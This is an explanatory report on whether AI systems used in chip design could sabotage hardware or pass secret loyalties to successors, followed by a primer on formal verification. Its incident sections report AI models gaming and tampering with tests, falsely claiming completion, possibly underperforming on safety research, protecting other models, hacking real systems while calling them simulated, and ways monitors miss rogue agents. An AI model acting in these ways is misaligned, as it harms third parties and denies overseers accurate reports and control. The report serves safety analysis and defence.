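An employee or contractor could direct or alter an AI system to do damage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service as possible motives. It considers such attacks moderately likely. The threat of prosecution deters people, but those who go ahead already have access and know where monitoring is weak.

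In some threat models, senior executives are a greater concern than other staff because they can often override security controls and can explain unusual access as a business need. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* adds that company leaders will be among the last people AI replaces, so they will keep their access after most of their colleagues have gone.

Those colleagues are an important safeguard today, because an executive who wanted to corrupt a model would need engineers to do the work, and any of them could refuse or report it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this protection disappears once AI systems that follow orders do the research. The same reasoning applies to a chip team. Someone who wants to alter a large design now has to get the change past many other engineers. If agents write, test and review the code, fewer engineers will be there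 to notice.

An AI system that helps an insider commit sabotage may be following instructions from senior staff, as its developers trained it to do. A company could therefore face this threat even if its AI systems passed every test for misalignment.

### Outsiders

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attack AI systems in this way, because states have money, skilled teams and experience of sabotaging industrial equipment. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. But a government caught attacking another country's companies risks retaliation. Terrorist groups might try cruder attacks, with less chance of success. Criminals have little reason to try, because ransomware and theft pay better.

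Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries will sabotage a rival's AI project if they fear the rival will dominate them or lose control of its AI. This sabotage could range from covertly degrading training runs to physically damaging datacenters. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter reckless projects, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. Such sabotage doesn't require an AI system's help, and a datacenter would be just as exposed if people had designed every part of it.

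To sabotage a chip through an AI design tool, an outsider would have to compromise the tool, the model behind it or that model's training data. Some training data is public, so the attacker may not need access to the company. Zang and colleagues list tampered training data as one reason for engineers to be wary of design agents, and the survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) reports that language models can produce malicious circuit changes. These surveys cover chip security in general, and they treat the AI system as a tool that someone else uses, with no aims of its own.

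Delaney and colleagues consider outsiders only if they work with an insider, reasoning that a company's internal model is probably no easier to steal than its public one. That reasoning makes sense for theft, but it doesn't cover tampering with a design tool, which a chip company may have bought from another firm.

### What sabotage could do to later systems

Security engineers usually sort harm into losses of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Leaked information is a loss of confidentiality, and a datacenter that stops working is a loss of availability. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the system. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of AI integrity covers models and their data, as well as the infrastructure for training and running models. In the table below, degraded performance, unreliable safety measurements and lasting influence over successors are losses of integrity.

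| Effect | Possible result for a later system | Argued for software or training | Argued for hardware or datacenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | Training costs more or yields a weaker model | Yes, by Banerjee and Aarne and Hendrycks and colleagues | In part; *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* covers inferior circuits, but not their effect on later AI |
| Unreliable safety measurements | Developers trust a model that they should have held back | Yes, by Anthropic, Clymer and colleagues and the UK institute | No |
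| Leaked information | A rival obtains the model | Yes, by Delaney and colleagues | In part; governments worry about hidden access to chips that other countries designed |
| Lost availability | Training stops or starts late | Yes, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, by Hendrycks and colleagues, for attacks by states |
| Lasting influence over successors | Later models inherit an aim or a loyalty | Yes, by Forethought, Anthropic and Delaney and colleagues | Only by analogy |

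Degraded performance and lost availability are the best-supported effects of sabotage on the hardware side, and also the ones a company is most likely to notice. If every accelerator in a fleet of a million ran 5% slower than it should, the owner would in effect lose 50,000 of them and have a strong financial reason to find out why. Banerjee and Aarne think the market already deals well with availability because every outage costs revenue.

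Unreliable safety measurements are more worrying, because a developer could act on them without knowing that anything was wrong. Hardware could in principle contribute, since companies test new models on physical chips, which can suffer from silent data corruption. But random errors would be more likely to make a model look broken than safe. None of these works explains how an AI system could use a flawed chip to produce a falsely reassuring safety test result.

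It is even harder to see how a chip could pass on an aim. A model's aims come from its training, and an accelerator runs whatever model its owner loads. A compromised chip might give someone access to a model, but they would still have to change the model or its training.

Several of the works mention hardware but set it aside. Banerjee and Aarne rule attacks on training infrastructure out of scope, though they call them quite plausible, especially in an arms race between the United States and China. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, describes a misaligned system that could prevent its own replacement, so that developers could no longer go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen discusses hardware mainly as a possible limit on the speed of progress or a way to increase it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how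 to protect against covert sabotage by states and against misaligned AI as a kind of insider.

### Thompson's argument about trusting tools

The oldest relevant argument comes from "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. People write programs as source code, which a tool called a compiler translates into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson showed that a compiler can add malicious behaviour to a program that appears nowhere in the program's source code. Reading the compiler's own source code doesn't rule this out, because another compiler had to translate that code too.

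*LLMs Poison and Trust* quotes Thompson's conclusion that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anybody can meet that standard, and checking source code cannot remove the need to trust the tools that process it.

Chip designers depend on more such tools than programmers do. An engineer may read every line of the RTL and find it correct, but the factory receives a layout that several tools have produced from it. Someone still has to verify that the layout matches the RTL.

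Engineers already do this with equivalence checks, mainly to catch accidental errors. But the checker is itself a program, and it runs on chips from an earlier round of the same process. A company can't inspect every earlier program and chip that the checker depends on. If it runs checkers from two unrelated suppliers, however, a malicious change would have to get past both, provided the AI system editing the design can't modify them.

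Thompson showed that this kind of sabotage is possible but did not estimate how often it happens. Programmers have kept using compilers they did not write for more than forty years, mostly without this kind of trouble. His argument is most useful for deciding what a check has established. For example, an engineer who approves an AI system's RTL has not checked the chip that is made from it.

### Loyalties passed from one generation to the next

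*Is a self-iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson-style trojans?* asks whether Thompson's problem also arises when AI systems build their own successors. The best-developed version of this idea is secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests and has not told its operators or auditors.

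Forethought describes how such a loyalty could spread. The head of an AI company first replaces researchers with AI systems that openly follow orders, then tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does most of the work on the one after it and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the company's models go into government or military equipment, where auditors test them carefully, but the tampering happened years earlier inside the company. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* credits Davidson with a similar scenario, in which loyal systems interfere with their own training so that their successors share the loyalty.

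This would be very hard to do today. Forethought says that current methods take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, and that the deception they produce is basic and easy to discover. Its scenario depends on much more capable AI and on companies that have automated most of their research. Even then, detection might improve as quickly as concealment. Forethought worries that auditors may have weaker AI systems than the company they audit, or too little access to its models and training data.

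A loyalty could also be lost or detected at any handover. If it had a 90% chance of reaching the next generation undetected, it would survive five handovers about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If better audits cut that chance to 50% per handover, it would survive all five about 3% of the time. The true figures are unknown, and the chances would not be independent, since a method that evaded the audits once might do so again. But the example shows why it helps to audit every generation, including models that a company uses only internally.

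In all these accounts, the loyalty passes through training, and none involves chips. A loyal model that also worked on chips would resemble an insider who expects its successors to share its goals, which could give it more reason to attempt slow sabotage.

### The case that hardware is an unlikely route

A model that sabotaged a chip to influence its successors would have to wait a long time for any effect. The company will probably have replaced the model several times before tape-out, and may have changed its plans for the chip. Anthropic argues that sabotage of training data today would have to survive later audits, which it expects to be stronger, but it considers this only a weak protection. The much longer delay for chips strengthens the argument, though better audits of models will not necessarily find faults in hardware. The delay would matter less if successors shared the model's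 loyalty, as in Forethought's scenario. That requires the model to have already influenced its successors by some other means, in which case it would have less need to sabotage the chip.

Many companies also share the work, as they did on Jalapeño, so an AI system at one of them would control only part of the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that countries wanting a datacenter they could all trust would need confidence that none of the many suppliers, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. Dividing the work makes it harder for one actor to control the finished chip, but it also creates more places where someone could interfere. The division helps only if a later company checks what an earlier one did.

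The same work gives sceptics some support, since it says hardware backdoors (hidden means of access) are not necessarily a concern in most security situations and treats them as important mainly when the opponent is among the most capable states. Several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips were insecure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests further protections for chips designed by rival blocs of countries. The blocs could design a chip together and justify each choice, or each could supply overlapping parts so that neither has to trust the other's. They could also prevent the designer from accessing the chips later, since a backdoor is of little use to someone who can't reach it. This protection would work less well against an AI system whose successors run on the chips.

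The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so revisions after physical testing could remove a deliberate fault without anyone realising it was deliberate. But testing may miss some faults. Banerjee and Aarne note that in AI models, general loss of performance is fairly easy to measure, while behaviour that appears only in certain situations can go unseen. Researchers who study hardware trojans, which are deliberate malicious changes to circuits, are concerned with the same difficulty.

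Many of the AI systems now in use are also too narrow to plan anything. Neither AlphaChip nor Google's cooling software represents a successor in any way. This is a strong reason to doubt that such tools have misaligned aims, though an outsider could still tamper with one. The argument applies less and less to new products, because the agents that edit RTL and operate design software run on the same kind of general-purpose language model that the threat models describe.

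The best reason for doubt is that software offers easier targets. Someone who wants to change a future model's aims can try to influence its training directly, without the expense and delay of developing a chip. There is also far more AI-written software research than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about 10^12 tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read working full time. A chip project, by comparison, ends in one design that goes through a series of formal checks. Even for software, Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI at its current capability, but they expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

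The published replies do not show that hardware would be the better target. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* argues more narrowly that adopting new hardware means changing security-critical code. A company that brings in new accelerators and network equipment every year has to keep rewriting the software that protects them. An AI system that helps with the new hardware may therefore also get access to that software, and a reviewer who looked only at the chip would miss that access.

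## What do tests and incidents show about sabotage by current models?

During 2026, developers and outside researchers have published a good deal about how models behave in tests and on real computer systems. The risk of sabotage depends on whether a model could carry it out, whether it tends to try, and whether anyone would notice. A model may cheat often but be too clumsy to get away with much, and most of the reassuring evidence so far is about this clumsiness.

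### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that this was an increase from the February rating of very low. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2.

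The rating depends on a chain of claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harmful work unseen), and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does, and it expects little harm if such misalignment appears only in certain situations. Safeguards such as monitoring are a backup in case one of these claims is wrong. Anthropic thinks they would be likely to prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases, but only "somewhat likely" if a model had severe, hidden misalignment in everything it did. For that case, Anthropic relies mainly on its belief that no such model exists.

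Anthropic also expects less catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models than from its own use of them, but again considers its safeguards only somewhat likely to prevent such harm. A chip company that used Claude to edit RTL would be one such customer.

METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic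 withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some lapses are public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the most serious of these criticisms, because a test that dangerous models would often pass provides little reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and its assessment passes 95% of safe models. If the assessment also passes 60% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 6.6%. If it passes 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.2%. Nobody knows the true rates, because no developer has enough dangerously misaligned frontier models to measure them.

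Models' limited capability helps protect against sabotage, but developers are working hard to make models more capable. Limited capability was part of the reason METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were much weaker than current models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models now solve nearly all the tasks in its best task-based tests of automated research, so the tests can no longer measure how much a new model has improved.

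In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. If capable evaluators can't agree months later on whether a model has passed a threshold, a developer could lose the protection of its models' limited capability without noticing.

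### METR's study inside four companies

The most detailed public evidence about what agents could do without being caught comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. With the companies' cooperation, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether an agent could start a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge and pursue aims the company might oppose.

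METR tested the companies' models on difficult tasks and examined how each company supervised its agents. It also placed a red-teamer, a researcher who plays the attacker, inside Anthropic. David Rein spent three weeks there imagining he was a malicious Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment, according to a podcast on the results (Wiblin, 2026).

METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. At Anthropic, a minimal deployment meant roughly enough computing power to run one copy of a frontier model. The motive METR had in mind was that agents often work with a fixed allowance of computing power and can fail a task when it runs out, so they have a reason to take more. Training strengthens this tendency whenever it rewards cheating that the developer has not noticed.

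The agents did cheat a lot on METR's hardest tasks. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the test in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. One agent, asked to speed up a program, tampered with the test that timed it. Agents sometimes also tried to hide what they had done. Companies usually report much lower rates of cheating, and Wiblin attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks.

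But the same agents were bad at the planning a larger operation would need. Rein wrote 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell them apart. They did little better than chance. METR (2026) notes a similar pattern in a progress report. Current agents can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write, because they can test each attempt and try again, but they do much worse without quick feedback. In another experiment, Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four runs.

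Rein found that Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any particular rogue action, and the company fixed problems as he reported them. He still expected Anthropic to discover a rogue agent within days, or at most weeks, because the agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything important. A monitor with an independent 2% chance of catching each action would catch at least one of 200 actions about 98% of the time (1 − 0.98^200). After discovering the agent, the company could find and undo most of what it had done.

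The reassuring findings about clumsy agents and early discovery apply to last winter's models. Models released since then are more capable, and METR planned to repeat the study later in the year.

### Claude on the open internet

Four incidents at Anthropic show what models do when an exercise turns out to be real. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth in September. In each, Claude was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly and left the connection open.

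| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence against this |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised this was wrong |
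| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning had described the targets as simulated. By September Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

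Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults. One is recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even if this could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

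The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, so a mistaken connection can't explain what happened there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The test ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such exercises, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use of Claude.

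The cases Anthropic published in October were milder but involved more ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considers the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier.

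### Working around an obstacle and intending sabotage

In most of the October cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. That is a serious fault, but it differs from sabotage. An agent that works around restrictions is trying to finish its task, so it should behave well once the restriction is gone or it has permission to give up, whereas a saboteur would look for chances to cause damage even when the honest solution was easy.

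The four earlier incidents fit the first description. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between copies of Claude, and no attempt to hide evidence. In some runs the model tried to stop. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A determined saboteur would probably have ignored those clues. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access to investigate all four cases.

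Tests have produced behaviour closer to sabotage. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. Agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. Protecting another model is especially relevant here, because a model that does so could also help its successor avoid correction. The case studies establish that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary engineering work, where a model would rarely face such a conflict.

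The lack of malicious intent is only partly reassuring for an overseer of chip design. An agent that edits the timing file because it can't otherwise meet its speed target may produce the same slow chip as a saboteur. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. If the agent was reckless, it may be enough to protect the file and let the agent report that the target can't be met, but the company would also have to suspect the rest of a saboteur's work.

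### OpenAI's models

OpenAI has had similar problems. It disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September, according to Last Week in AI (2026). One case that drew wide attention involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, discusses it alongside patterns that METR has seen across the industry. (Painter is METR's president.)

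OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's capabilities and risks, also contain evidence of dishonesty. Wiblin cites the card for GPT-5.5, which reports that the model claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. In a newer and more troubling result, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has highlighted for its progress in designing processors, underperforms on safety research tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*). The model may lack the skill, or it may be holding back. Researchers can test this by comparing its results with those on equally difficult tasks unrelated to safety. If it did worse only on safety research, this would be closer to the sabotage that threat models describe than anything in Anthropic's four incidents.

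After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra of METR, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

Slower training may give a developer more time to correct such faults, but it doesn't limit what the developer's existing models are allowed to do, and the developer's own chip team might get access to a new model long before customers do. For chip design, it would be more useful to require a model to pass a test before it can edit production RTL.

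### From software to hardware

All of these incidents happened in software, and none of the tests asked a model to design a chip, a grid connection or a datacenter, so any conclusion about sabotage in hardware is an extrapolation. One of METR's open-ended challenges, working out how to mimic sunlight, came closer to physical engineering than the rest. The incident closest to hardware involved Sakana's kernel-writing system, which exploited a flaw in its own test, but kernels are also software.

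The evidence about cheating probably applies best to chip design. Models misbehaved most when a task was very hard or had no legitimate solution, as in METR's hardest tests and the impossible programming task given to GPT-5.5. Chip design has many such tasks. For example, an engineer may ask for 10% less area from a circuit that specialists have already optimised, when it isn't known whether that is possible. A team that rewards only improvements will put its agents under the same pressure to cheat as METR's tasks did. The team could reduce that pressure by accepting "no improvement found" as a good answer. It could also occasionally set tasks it knows are impossible, to check what the agent reports.

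Evidence that agents are clumsy at sabotage is harder to transfer to chip design. Chip tools return scores for area, power and speed, so agents should become very good at improving circuits. A plan to damage a successor would offer almost no feedback, since nobody would learn for months or years whether it had worked, and METR found agents weak at this sort of planning. On the other hand, a single harmful change to RTL would not require an agent to keep itself running and avoid discovery through many separate actions, as the larger operations METR considered did. The monitor in the earlier example would have a 2% chance of catching one change, compared with a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200 actions. If it missed the change, the chip's own verification would have to catch it.

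Monitoring may also work less well for design work. After the incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that can block an action as it happens and found that they reliably caught the same behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. The behaviour these monitors were looking for was recognisable, such as an attack on another company's server. A line of chip code that gives a signal the wrong width looks like any other line, and a monitor would need to understand the design to detect the error.

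A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Conversely, the Mythos 5 incident suggests that a model can use the idea that it is in a simulation as an excuse to do harm. A design agent that mistook production RTL for a practice exercise might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Cotra also argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and wants evaluators to publish far more of their evidence so that outside scientists can judge it.

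The clearest difference between software and hardware is time. The break-in involving the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, even though it had the transcripts and knew roughly what it was looking for. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant set. It then searched about 481 million to be confident that there were no other incidents of similar severity. A chip can go from finished RTL to working samples in less than those seven months. If engineers found such an incident in a design agent's past work after tape-out, they would have to recheck everything the agent had contributed, which they could do only if they had recorded which changes it made.

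A direct test of hardware sabotage would be fairly simple to set up. A chip company could adapt the UK AI Security Institute's research scenarios by giving an agent many copies of one circuit to improve, and telling it in half of the runs that the chip will train its replacement. Engineers would compare how many faults they found in each half. They would need many runs, because design errors are common even without sabotage and a small difference could easily be due to chance. If honest versions failed verification 10% of the time, engineers would need roughly 700 runs in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

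## Can a chip design be verified without trusting its designer?

If engineers could check everything a chip design might do against what they wanted, it would not matter whether an AI designer had made a mistake, taken a shortcut or attempted sabotage. Chip companies have five main methods for checking a design before manufacture, and each covers part of that comparison. All five check design files, so only physical inspection can show whether the factory made the circuit as designed.

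| Method | What it takes in | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | RTL or a netlist, test inputs and expected results | The design gives the expected results for those inputs | Every input that nobody tried |
| Coverage | Records of the tests and a list of situations to reach | Which lines of code and which listed situations the tests reached | Whether the results were right, and any situation missing from the list |
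| Emulation | A copy of the design in special hardware, and real software | The design runs that software correctly | Inputs that the software never produces, and physical effects such as signal delay |
| Property checking | RTL, a precise requirement and assumptions about the inputs | The requirement holds for every permitted input, or an example breaks it | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
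| Equivalence checking | Two versions of a circuit and assumptions about the inputs | Both behave the same for every permitted input, or an example shows a difference | Mistakes that both versions share |

Coverage is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a test fills the faulty 16-entry buffer described earlier and then empties it. Line coverage is 100% because the test runs every line of the buffer's code, but the test will still pass if nothing compares the entries that come out with those that went in. Engineers also list situations that the tests should reach, such as a read and a write arriving together while the buffer is full, but a situation they leave out can't lower the coverage score. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, conclude that no single coverage measure can show that verification is complete.

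Emulation is much faster than software simulation. A simulator running at 1,000 clock cycles a second would need about 23 days to reproduce one second of work by a large 2 GHz chip, while an emulator running at a million cycles a second would need about 33 minutes. For the MI455X accelerator, AMD used emulation models of up to 20 billion gates, according to Synopsys. But even on an emulator, ordinary workloads seldom produce the unusual inputs that expose a rare fault.

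### Why simulation can't try everything

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, because each number can take 2^32 values. Testing them all would take about 585 years on a machine that checks a billion a second, or about seven months on a thousand such machines. But a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers and adds a third has 2^96 possible inputs, and testing those on the same thousand machines would take about 2.5 billion years.

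Some circuits in AI chips are small enough to test on every possible input. Accelerators often work with 8-bit numbers, and a multiplier for two of these has only 65,536 possible input pairs. Complete testing is less practical for a matrix engine, which adds up many products at once and so has many more possible inputs. *RTLREX* (2026), a paper on recovering readable RTL from netlists, includes a circuit that adds up 13 products and has 830 input bits, which gives about 10^250 combinations.

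Engineers test a sample of a chip's possible inputs, partly random and partly aimed at likely trouble spots. This can easily miss rare errors, such as the division fault in Intel's Pentium. Intel estimated that the fault gave one wrong answer in about nine billion random divisions, so a simulator doing 1,000 divisions a second would take more than three months, on average, to find one. The error was in a table the circuit used, not in the division method itself, so a proof that the method was correct would have missed it.

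After the Pentium fault, AMD worked with outside specialists to prove that division on its K5 processor was correct, and later proofs for its Athlon processor found errors that many millions of test cases had missed. In 2009 Intel engineers reported that they had made formal verification the main check on the part of the Core i7 that carries out instructions, and had dropped coverage-driven testing of that part.

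Arithmetic is well suited to proof because a published standard defines the right answer to each division. AI accelerators are harder to verify this way because their matrix engines may round intermediate sums in ways that no standard prescribes. The company therefore has to decide which answers count as correct before anyone can prove that the circuit produces them.

### A proof in eight rows

Suppose an AI system proposes replacing (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with a AND (b OR c). The original needs three logic gates and the replacement needs two. Each signal is either 0 or 1. AND gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is. Three signals have 2^3 = 8 combinations, so an engineer can check them all by hand:

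| a | b | c | a AND b | a AND c | Original | b OR c | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | **1** |

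The original and the replacement agree in every row, so they are equivalent. The engineer doesn't need to know who proposed the change or why. If the AI system had proposed a OR (b AND c) instead, the engineer would have found the mistake in the row with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, where the original gives 0 and the proposal gives 1. Engineers call such a row a counterexample.

### How solvers handle large circuits

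A table listing the output for every combination of 64 input bits would be too long to write out. An equivalence checker instead connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a comparison circuit that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, then searches for an input that makes the comparison circuit output 1. If no such input exists, the two circuits are equivalent.

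The solver can rule out many inputs at once by fixing some values and working out what follows. In the example, setting a to 0 makes both circuits give 0 whatever b and c are, which settles four rows in one step. Setting a to 1 reduces both circuits to b OR c, which settles the other four. In a larger circuit, the solver tries values in the same way, and when they lead to a contradiction, it records the combination responsible and skips every later case that contains it.

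Equivalence checkers also exploit the fact that a rewrite usually leaves much of a circuit unchanged. They look for internal signals that seem to match in the two versions, prove that the matches near the inputs are real, and use those results to prove the next ones. This replaces one enormous proof with thousands of small ones. The method works less well after a thorough reorganisation, which leaves fewer signals to match.

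Multiplication is particularly hard to verify because many of a product's bits depend on most of the input bits, and two multipliers with different structures may have few internal signals in common. Engineers know of this difficulty from experience with current tools, and better algorithms could reduce it.

When a direct comparison of the netlist and the RTL gives no answer, *RTLREX* uses a language model agent to suggest which netlist signals correspond to which RTL expressions. The agent also assigns a checking method to each smaller proof. Conventional tools check the proofs, so if a suggestion is wrong, its proof fails and the system can't use it.

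### Why memory and timing make it harder

The circuits in the table have no memory, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Most of a chip also contains registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers can in principle be in any of 2^100 states, and a checker has to work out which of them can occur.

One method, bounded model checking, examines every possible sequence of inputs up to a fixed number of clock cycles. The faulty buffer raises its "full" signal at the seventeenth entry instead of the sixteenth. If it starts empty and accepts at most one entry per cycle, the error can't appear before the seventeenth cycle, so a check that covers only ten cycles will miss it.

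Induction can cover an unlimited number of cycles. An engineer can use it to prove that a correct buffer never holds more than 16 entries. An empty buffer is within the limit. If the buffer holds 15 or fewer entries, adding one takes it to at most 16, and if it holds 16, the "full" signal stops any further entry. So the limit holds after every cycle. The proof fails for the faulty buffer, which accepts another entry when it already holds 16.

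The choice of statement affects whether the tool can complete a proof. Suppose the engineer asks it to prove only that the buffer never holds exactly 20 entries, which is true. The tool may start from a buffer with 19 entries and add a twentieth, because the "full" signal comes on only at 16. It then can't complete the proof, because it has no statement ruling out 19 entries. The stronger statement about 16 entries is easier to prove. Much of the skill in formal verification lies in finding such statements, called inductive invariants. *NeuroAbs* (2026) lists bounded checking, induction and property-directed reachability among the main methods of property checking. Property-directed reachability builds up inductive invariants automatically. The paper also describes the size of modern circuits as a major obstacle to all three methods.

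A rewrite that changes when a result arrives causes a separate problem. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of OpenAI's November report on chip design, describes a multiplier for Jalapeño that OpenAI's models made about 15% smaller while cutting its delay from two clock cycles to one. A checker that compares the two versions cycle by cycle would report a difference even if every product was correct. Engineers need sequential equivalence checking, which takes account of stored values, and they have to specify how the outputs line up in time. They also need to confirm that the surrounding circuits can handle a result that arrives a cycle earlier.

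None of this shows whether signals travel fast enough through the finished wires. Two circuits can be logically equivalent even if one is too slow for its clock, so timing analysis remains a separate part of sign-off.

### What a proof depends on

A proof removes the need to trust the designer, but engineers still have to trust what they gave the checker. For an equivalence check, that includes the original circuit. If the original has a buffer error, a faithful rewrite will have it too, and the checker will correctly report that the two circuits behave the same.

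Property checking covers only the requirements that someone has stated. An engineer could prove that a buffer never holds more than 16 entries and still ship one that returns them in the wrong order, if nobody wrote a requirement about order.

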